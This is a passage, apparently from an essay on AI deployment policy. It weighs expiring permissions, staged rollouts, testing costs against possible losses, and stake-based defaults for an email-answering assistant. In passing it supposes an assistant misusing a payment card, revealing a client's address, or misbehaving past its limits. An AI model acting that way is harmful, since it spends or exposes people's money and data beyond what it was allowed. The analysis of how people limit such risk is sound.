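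A permission can expire too. The company might let 10% of customers use the email feature for six months, after which the feature turns off unless the company has shown that it works acceptably. This gives the company a strong reason to collect evidence, which a permanent permission would not. But the expiry has to be believable. If customers have dismissed the staff who used to answer their email, they will press for an extension whatever the evidence shows. It is easier to let the permission lapse if the stage is small and early users are required to keep another way of answering email.

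Short expiry dates can make testing pointless. Suppose a new model replaces the old one after ten weeks, the possible loss stays at $5 million, and every assessment has to start again. A six-week test leaves only four weeks of use, worth $40,000, which is less than the test's $50,000 cost. The company should then allow the feature if the chance of a flaw is below 1.7%, stage it if the chance is between 1.7% and 4.8%, and refuse it if the chance is higher. It can make testing worthwhile again by keeping models longer, automating the test, or screening changes so that evidence about one model can count towards the next.

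### Can a default depend on the stakes?

The damage a use could do is often easier to estimate than its likelihood. For example, a payment card's limit is known even when nobody knows whether an assistant will misuse the card. A sensible default could therefore depend on the size of the possible loss, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the people who would bear it had agreed to the risk. A use with small, reversible losses could be allowed at once. One with larger losses could begin with a limited stage, and one with catastrophic losses would have to wait for a test, because even a trial that could do only 10% of the damage would be too risky.

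This also means that companies can justify a more permissive default by limiting the possible loss. If software outside the model limits the total loss from the email feature to $500,000, the company in the example should allow it at any p. The limit has to hold even when the model misbehaves, and it has to cover every serious kind of harm, including those a spending cap wouldn't prevent, such as an assistant revealing a client's address.

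The possible loss also has to be added up over everyone to whom the default applies, since one flaw can affect them all.
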